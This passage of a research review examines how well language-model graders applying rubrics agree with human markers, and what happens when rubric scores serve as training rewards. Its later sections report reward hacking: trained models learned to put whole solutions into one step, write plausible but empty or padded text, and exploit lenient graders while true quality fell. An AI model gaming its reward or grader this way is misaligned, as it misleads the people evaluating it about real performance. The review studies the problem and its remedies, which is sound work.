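correlation of shared views = cor(M, H) / √(cor(M₁, M₂) × cor(H₁, H₂))

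It estimates how closely the average verdict of a very large panel of such graders would match that of a very large panel of people. The result would be 1 if graders and people differed only through independent errors. For linguistic acceptability it is 0.58, so even an unlimited panel would account for only about a third of the variance in the human verdict.

Mukherjee and colleagues also used results from panels of one to five automated graders to estimate how larger panels would perform. On task quality, two graders matched a single human rater. The researchers estimate that no number of these graders would match a human rater on the other two qualities, although the shortfall is small. For linguistic acceptability, an unlimited panel would correlate at about 0.40 with the average of two people, compared with about 0.43 for a third person.

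Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion about legal reasoning in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, but on weaker evidence. Three models scored how thoroughly GPT-5.4 had analysed cases from the European Court of Human Rights. The models' scores had an α of 0.41, but each model's scores correlated at only 0.16 to 0.33 with the average of three law students' scores. The students' own α was just 0.09, mainly because most of their scores were at the top of the scale. With an average that noisy, the models' scores would be expected to correlate with it at only about 0.3 even if the models and students held exactly the same view.

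### What the experiment was too small to exclude

Han and Kim detected no change in agreement with the experts on summaries, but, as they warn, this does not show that agreement stayed the same. The 320 summaries in the test came from only 20 news articles, and the interval runs from a fall of 0.037 to a rise of 0.021. They ran no equivalence test.

A real improvement could also have been too small to detect, because averaging five graders already removes most of their independent errors. If α is treated as a single-grader ICC, the reliability of the five-grader average rose only from 0.87 to 0.90. Even if all the new agreement came from fewer independent errors, the expected rise in tau is only about 0.01. The experiment rules out a large move towards the experts, but not a gain that small.

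The procedure looks worse when compared with the control. On all three datasets, the combined score agreed less with people after Opus 5.5 rewrote the contested clauses than after it rewrote the random ones, by 0.022, 0.007 and 0.012. The interval for each difference includes zero, though only barely on summaries, and three differences would all point the same way by chance one time in four. These results only weakly suggest that settling disputed clauses without human help may do harm.

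### Dropping the contested items

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CalibratedRubric*, used the same signal and got what looks like the opposite result. Their method removes items on which graders disagree instead of rewriting them. If all the graders agree on a of the n responses they judged on an item, its score is

(a + 1) / (n + 2)

With a limit of 0.80, an item is kept if the graders were unanimous on nine of ten responses (0.83) and removed if they were unanimous on only eight (0.75). On JudgmentBench, a set of legal tasks, this filtering raised the kappa between the graders' majority verdict and human labels from 0.60 to 0.74.

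An older rule kept only items with unanimous verdicts on every response. If each of K graders errs with probability ε, independently, the chance that an item survives M responses is

[(1 − ε)ᴷ + εᴷ]ᴹ

If three graders were each wrong 4.5% of the time, a quarter of the items would remain after ten responses and about 6% after twenty, no matter how good the items were. The softer limit avoids this loss.

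Dropping items can raise agreement without improving any judgement. Suppose graders match people 95% of the time on six clear items and 60% of the time on four contested ones. Overall agreement is 81%. Dropping the contested items raises it to 95%, although the remaining verdicts are unchanged. Han and Kim's procedure kept the contested clauses, so agreement with people could improve only if the scores improved. The two results are therefore compatible.

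Dropping items makes the rubric cover less. The filter kept 286 of 624 items on one set of financial tasks and 81 of 195 on another. The near-perfect kappas of 0.97 on these sets measure agreement with labels from a language model, so they are not evidence of agreement with people. Chen and colleagues do not report how many items the filter kept on JudgmentBench.

In physics, the first items dropped would often be those that come closest to measuring reasoning, such as Logical Progression in the Minnesota rubric or Rodenhausen and Moore's "Reflection", on which human graders also had trouble agreeing.

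The filter also keeps any item on which the graders share a mistake. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that consistent grading is necessary but not sufficient for experts to endorse an item. On JudgmentBench, the graders' agreement with each other on an item had a correlation of only 0.13 with their agreement with people. The models also awarded 56% to 63% of the items there, while people awarded 47%.

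Like the Indian Olympiad rewrites, human scores can help deal with an unclear rubric. In *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores*, Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026) have a model turn the rubric into a fixed checklist, then use 200 human-scored responses to learn how the checklist results translate into human scores. On student essays, GPT-4o's QWK with the human scores was 0.71 with this method and 0.44 when it applied the rubric directly. But simpler methods did better on a set of summaries when two Llama models were the graders.

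### One item at a time or the whole rubric at once

Graders can also disagree because they lose track of a long rubric, as GPT-4 did with a 22-item rubric at ETH Zurich. Two studies from 2026 give conflicting advice on whether to judge each item in a separate prompt.

In *RUBRICEVAL*, Pan, Lin and colleagues (2026) favour separate prompts. Their benchmark contains 3,486 decisions about whether a model's response satisfies one item, such as a length limit or a required tone. They report balanced accuracy, which is the average of a grader's accuracy on satisfied items and its accuracy on unsatisfied items, so guessing scores 50%. GPT-4o scored 84% on the easy set but 56% on the hard set, where Gemini 3 Pro scored 83%.

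When GPT-4.1 gave reasons before each verdict, it scored 82% judging items separately and 70% judging the whole checklist at once. Separate judging with reasons also brought different graders' totals closer together. Three models scoring the same responses gave totals from 55% to 80% in one pass without reasons, and from 62% to 74% item by item with reasons.

However, the way Pan and colleagues built the benchmark favours separate judging. They kept only items on which four models had disagreed when grading the whole checklist. For the easy set, the correct label was the verdict those models agreed on when they judged the item separately. For the hard set, two other models decided the label. People checked 160 labels and agreed with 85% of them.

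*Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, compared grading methods against expert scores. The table gives the mean absolute error, as a share of the scale, on 48 biology answers and on 70 logs of AI agents trying to order DNA.

| Grader | Biology, whole rubric | Biology, item by item | DNA orders, whole rubric | DNA orders, item by item |
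|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.120 | 0.144 | 0.038 | 0.086 |
| GPT-4o | 0.131 | 0.146 | 0.045 | 0.076 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.152 | 0.136 | 0.041 | 0.086 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.175 | 0.148 | 0.105 | 0.131 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.263 | 0.155 | 0.060 | 0.081 |

In biology, separate prompts helped the three smaller models and slightly hurt the two larger ones. The differences are mostly too small to trust: the 95% interval for GPT-4.1 is 0.086 to 0.163 with the whole rubric and 0.096 to 0.201 item by item. On the DNA orders, the whole rubric did better for all five. Across RAND's four benchmarks, which also covered student essays and responses to harmful requests, the lowest errors with the whole rubric ranged from 0.04 to 0.12. (The report's discussion prints the lower figure as 0.4, which its own tables contradict.)

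Dev and colleagues recommend putting the whole rubric in one prompt by default. But they measured the error in the total score, where mistakes on single items can cancel, whereas Pan and colleagues counted every wrong item. One prompt may work well for a teacher who wants only a total, but a teacher who wants to tell students which step failed has more reason to pay for separate prompts.

### What carries over to physics

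The closest evidence to a physics exam comes from chemistry. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) presents open-source software that has the grader judge each rubric item separately. On 819 decisions about college students' written explanations, Gemini 3 Flash agreed with the human grading 78.0% of the time, and 80.7% when it was given five marked examples. RoBERTa, an older and much smaller model, had reached 86.8% after training on human-graded answers. It had learned how these markers interpreted the rubric items, which the rubric's wording may not make clear.

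Adding more graders had less effect. In a separate test on chatbot conversations, a majority vote of models from three companies matched the reference labels 57% of the time, compared with 60% for Gemini alone. One of the three models was very weak, so a better panel might have helped. Rao and Callison-Burch warn that "consistency cannot establish construct validity".

Physics items that ask for a particular equation or value resemble the task-quality scores in the Indian-language study, on which automated graders and people largely agreed. Items that ask students to justify a principle or explain a result are more like the other two qualities, and for these, agreement among models is a poor substitute for a physicist's mark. Five graders might also all mishandle carried-forward errors in the same way, penalising one slip several times when the rubric's author meant it to count once.

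Han and Kim suggest using disagreement to find the unclear clauses, and a small set of human labels or the original instructions to decide what those clauses mean. For a physics rubric, this would involve sending examiners the solutions on which the graders disagreed. In the energy-conservation example, one examiner's mark on any of the 30 disputed solutions would show which reading was intended.

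## Rubric grades used to train reasoning models

In all the studies described so far, the solutions were finished before anyone graded them. When developers train a model on rubric scores, the grading affects what the model writes later. The score serves as the reward, the number that training adjusts the model to increase, so the model writes more of whatever earns marks, whether or not it deserves them.

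Most of the training runs below use a method called GRPO or a close relative of it. The model writes several solutions to the same problem, often 8 or 16, and solution i gets an advantage based on its reward rᵢ:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Training makes solutions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. A grader can therefore add a point to every solution's grade without doing harm, but it does harm if it is lenient towards only some solutions. For this reason *QED-Nano* (2026), a paper on training a small model to prove theorems, compares graders by how well they reproduce the differences in grade between solutions to the same problem.

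### Rubrics as Rewards

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on medical and science questions. Larger models wrote a rubric for each question from a reference answer, and GPT-4o-mini graded the responses. In one version, the reward was the weighted share of items satisfied, with a weight of 1 for essential items, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding a named pitfall.

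The best version scored up to 31% higher on HealthBench and 7% higher on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, than a model trained on marks given without a rubric. GPT-4o-mini also graded HealthBench, so some of that gain may reflect the grader's biases. The GPQA-Diamond gain is better evidence because that test is scored against correct answers.

One published rubric is for a question about whether boric acid dissolves better in ethanol or benzene. With these weights, the right answer (ethanol) earns only 1 of the 5.3 available points, so a response that chose benzene but satisfied every other item would score 81%. Another item requires an explanation of "immulcifiers", apparently a misspelling of "emulsifiers" that the rubric-writing model copied from the question.

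### A separate reward for each step

A single score for the whole response also rewards or penalises all its steps together. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, had a language model judge the steps in about 1,000 maths solutions. In solutions with the right answer, it judged 18.2% of the steps to be wrong, and in solutions with the wrong answer, it judged 49.9% to be right.

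So that steps could be rewarded separately, GPT-5 first wrote several solutions to each of about 16,500 problems. After the final answers were checked, it compared the correct solutions with the flawed ones and wrote a rubric, usually with seven or eight items. Most items describe a reasoning step that a solution should contain. Others describe a pitfall, or a particularly elegant approach that earns a bonus.

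During training, the model has to divide its solutions into numbered steps. GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, decides whether each rubric item applies and names the step it belongs to. The required items share 0.8 points, the pitfalls −1 and the bonus items +1. For each step, the points are added up and compared with those for the same-numbered step in the other solutions:

rubric part = (points for the step − mean for that step) / standard deviation for that step

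The step's advantage is this rubric part plus an answer part. The answer part is the same for every step in the solution and depends mainly on whether the final answer is right.

In an example from the paper, the task is to find xy + 1/(xy), given that x + 1/y = 3 and y + 1/x = 4. Multiplying the equations gives xy + 2 + 1/(xy) = 12, so the answer is 10. The three required items are multiplying the equations, expanding the product and isolating xy + 1/(xy), each worth 0.8/3 ≈ 0.27 points. The pitfall is forgetting the 2, and the bonus is for not solving for x and y separately.

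Suppose the model writes four solutions, three correct and one that forgets the 2 and answers 12. (The actual training used eight per problem.) If the grader ties the bonus to step 1 and the missing result to step 3, the advantages are:

| Step | Points: correct solutions | Points: wrong solution | Advantage: correct solutions | Advantage: wrong solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Multiply the equations | 1.27 | 1.27 | 0.58 + 0 = 0.58 | −1.73 + 0 = −1.73 |
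| 2. Expand the product | 0.27 | −1 | 0.58 + 0.58 = 1.15 | −1.73 − 1.73 = −3.46 |
| 3. State the result | 0.27 | 0 | 0.58 + 0.58 = 1.15 | −1.73 − 1.73 = −3.46 |

Training still discourages the correct first step of the wrong solution, though only half as strongly as the mistake in step 2. Step 3 follows correctly from step 2 but gets the same penalty as the mistake, because the rubric makes no allowance for carried-forward errors.

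Keeping the two parts separate does not seem to entirely remove the incentive to game the rubric, though Xie and colleagues say it does. A step that earns undeserved points still gets a higher advantage than the same step in other solutions.

### Checking the grader

Two authors annotated 664 rubric items from 100 solutions written during training. The grader agreed with the human annotation on 89.3% of the items, with a kappa of 0.76. When the grader and the human annotation both named a specific step for an item, the steps matched 80.7% of the time. Xie and colleagues don't report how often the two annotators agreed with each other, or whether the grader was more often too generous or too harsh.

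This is a better check than most because the solutions came from ten points between training steps 20 and 200. *Eat Your Precision* (2026), a medical study, chose its training grader using 40 responses from the model before training, with other language models as the reference. But the 89.3% agreement figure pools all ten points, so it can't show whether agreement fell during training. Separate figures for each point would have revealed only a large fall, because with about 66 items per point, the margin of error would be at least seven percentage points.

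### Results against rewarding the final answer alone

The table gives average accuracy on six maths benchmarks, judged by final answers.

| Reward | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 53.4% | 54.6% |
| Final answer only | 67.3% | 72.3% |
| One rubric score for the whole response | 69.0% | 73.1% |
| Final answer plus rubric points for each step | 72.5% | 75.8% |

Step-wise rewards beat final-answer rewards by 5.3 and 3.5 points. The rubric grader wasn't used to compute these scores, so the gain can't simply come from answers tailored to that grader.

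The evidence for better reasoning is more limited. Another language model graded solutions to the 30 problems of the 2025 AIME, an American maths competition. It judged both the answer and every step correct in 14 solutions after step-wise training, and in 10 of 29 after training with one rubric score. There is no such figure for the model trained only on final answers.

Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, compared a model trained on final answers with one trained on rubric scores. They counted a problem as solved if at least one of 1,024 attempts had the right answer and reasoning that Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted. On the 2024 AIME, the answer-trained model solved 26.7% of the problems and the rubric-trained model solved 62.6%. Unexplained jumps to the right answer fell by 71%. Gemini matched human annotators well (F1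 of 0.90), but with so many attempts, even a low rate of wrongly accepted solutions could inflate the scores. If Gemini wrongly accepted 1% of flawed solutions, a problem with 70 flawed solutions and no sound ones would have about an even chance of counting as solved.

A model can also learn to exploit the way its reward is calculated. When Xie and colleagues left out the comparison between same-numbered steps, the model learned to put its entire solution into step 1, where it received all the rubric points. Its average accuracy fell to 56.8%.

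### Why agreement can fall when the grader stays the same

Suppose a model can answer a question in two ways. It can attempt a real derivation, which is correct 40% of the time and which the grader always marks accurately, or it can write plausible but empty text, which never deserves credit but receives it 90% of the time.

| Share of empty text | Average reward | Average human mark | Grader agrees with humans |
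|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.41 | 0.39 | 98% |
| 50% | 0.65 | 0.20 | 55% |
| 100% | 0.90 | 0 | 10% |

A check before training would find 98% agreement between the grader and human markers. But the grader scores empty text higher than an honest attempt, so training makes empty text more common. The reward more than doubles while the human mark falls to zero, even though the grader itself has not changed.

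Real graders have weaknesses of this kind. GPT-5.5 gave Indian Olympiad students too much credit for plausible work, and some FrontierScience items give half a point for a mention. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) reports that an automated grader overrated proofs that mirrored the rubric's structure, even when their central claims were false. A model has more chances to find such weaknesses in training than a student has in one exam, because training tries thousands of solutions and reinforces whatever scores well.

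### What happened to agreement during training

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained the same model with a weak grader and a strong one. Every 25 training steps, they checked the rubric items that had newly started to earn credit. They counted the credit as wrong if three leading models from different companies all rejected it.

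| Training grader and subject | Agreement with the three models before training | F1 against human experts | Wrong share of new credit during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, medicine | 82.9% | 76.3 | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini, science | 75.8% | 74.5 | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, medicine | 92.1% | 80.2 | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B, science | 92.1% | 80.1 | 19–28%, no upward trend |

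The weak grader was only four to six points worse than the strong one when checked against human experts' marks, but it gave about seven times as much undeserved credit during training. The experts had marked ordinary answers by GPT-4 models, not the answers produced in training.

The grader wrongly gave credit in three ways, about equally often. It accepted answers that met only part of a rubric item, treated something unstated as stated, or accepted a related but different claim. These proportions hardly changed during training, so the model seems to have triggered the same grader's mistakes more and more often.

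A strong grader did not solve the whole problem, because the rubrics were incomplete. In medicine, the three leading models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's on 78.4% when they judged without it. The trained answers were more complete but longer and less accurate. About 90% of the rubric weight was for including something, and very little was for avoiding errors. However, the instructions for judging without a rubric favoured short, accurate answers over long lists with mistakes, which probably widened the gap.

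Three other studies compared the rewarded behaviour with a separate measure of quality. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o-mini as the grader during training and had the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade the same answers every 20 steps. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) used criteria that physicians wrote and that were kept out of training, though a language model applied them. *Reward Design for Physical Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tracked the parts of a physics rubric separately.

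| Source | What training rewarded | Check on quality |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, science | Training grader's score kept rising | Stronger grader's score fell from 67.5% to about 46% |
| Yang and colleagues, medicine | Training grader's score rose to 72% | Stronger grader's score peaked at 31.2%, then averaged 28.2% late in training |
| *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, medicine | Rubric coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1 | Score on physicians' criteria fell from 54.1 to 26.0 |
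| *Reward Design for Physical Reasoning in Vision-Language Models*, Gemma 4 | Score for units rose from 0.77 to 0.88 | Correctness score fell from 0.26 to 0.14 |

The physics result is the most relevant to this report. Correctness fell even though it was part of the reward, while the easier score for units rose. The score for reasoning also fell slightly, from 0.60 to 0.55.

Yang and colleagues describe late answers that were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists. In science, every late answer reached the length limit, so truncation may explain some of the fall. Similarly, in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), a model that graded its own research plans gave them higher and higher scores, while stronger graders increasingly disagreed and the plans filled up with unnecessary detail.

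Rubric training can improve accuracy even when the reward is a simple sum. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, science training with such a reward raised the smaller model's accuracy on GPQA-Diamond from 41.1% to 44.7%. The researchers attribute the medical decline to the sum letting easy items make up for a missed essential one, as in the boric acid rubric.

### Remedies

Using a stronger grader during training helped most clearly in the study by Mahmoud and colleagues, but running it on every solution costs more. A cheaper option is to check the model occasionally with an independent grader and stop training when that grader's scores peak.

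Other remedies change the reward. Yang and colleagues left out a random 30–50% of the rubric items at each training step, so that no single trick would raise the reward every time. Leaving out half the items raised the average science score late in training from 50.4% to 57.4%, though the score still fell 16 points from its peak. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, an answer earned credit for related items only if it satisfied all of them and avoided a named failure. This raised the score on the physicians' criteria from 26.0 to 36.8, still well below the untrained model's 54.1. Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, compare responses separately on each aspect of quality, so that aspects with many rubric items don't outweigh the others.

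Most of these measurements compare one language model's grades with another's, and the model being trained could learn to fool both. Of the studies that followed grading through training, only Xie and colleagues' had people mark solutions produced during training. Reporting their 664 items separately for early and late training would show, at least roughly, whether the grader continued to agree with people.
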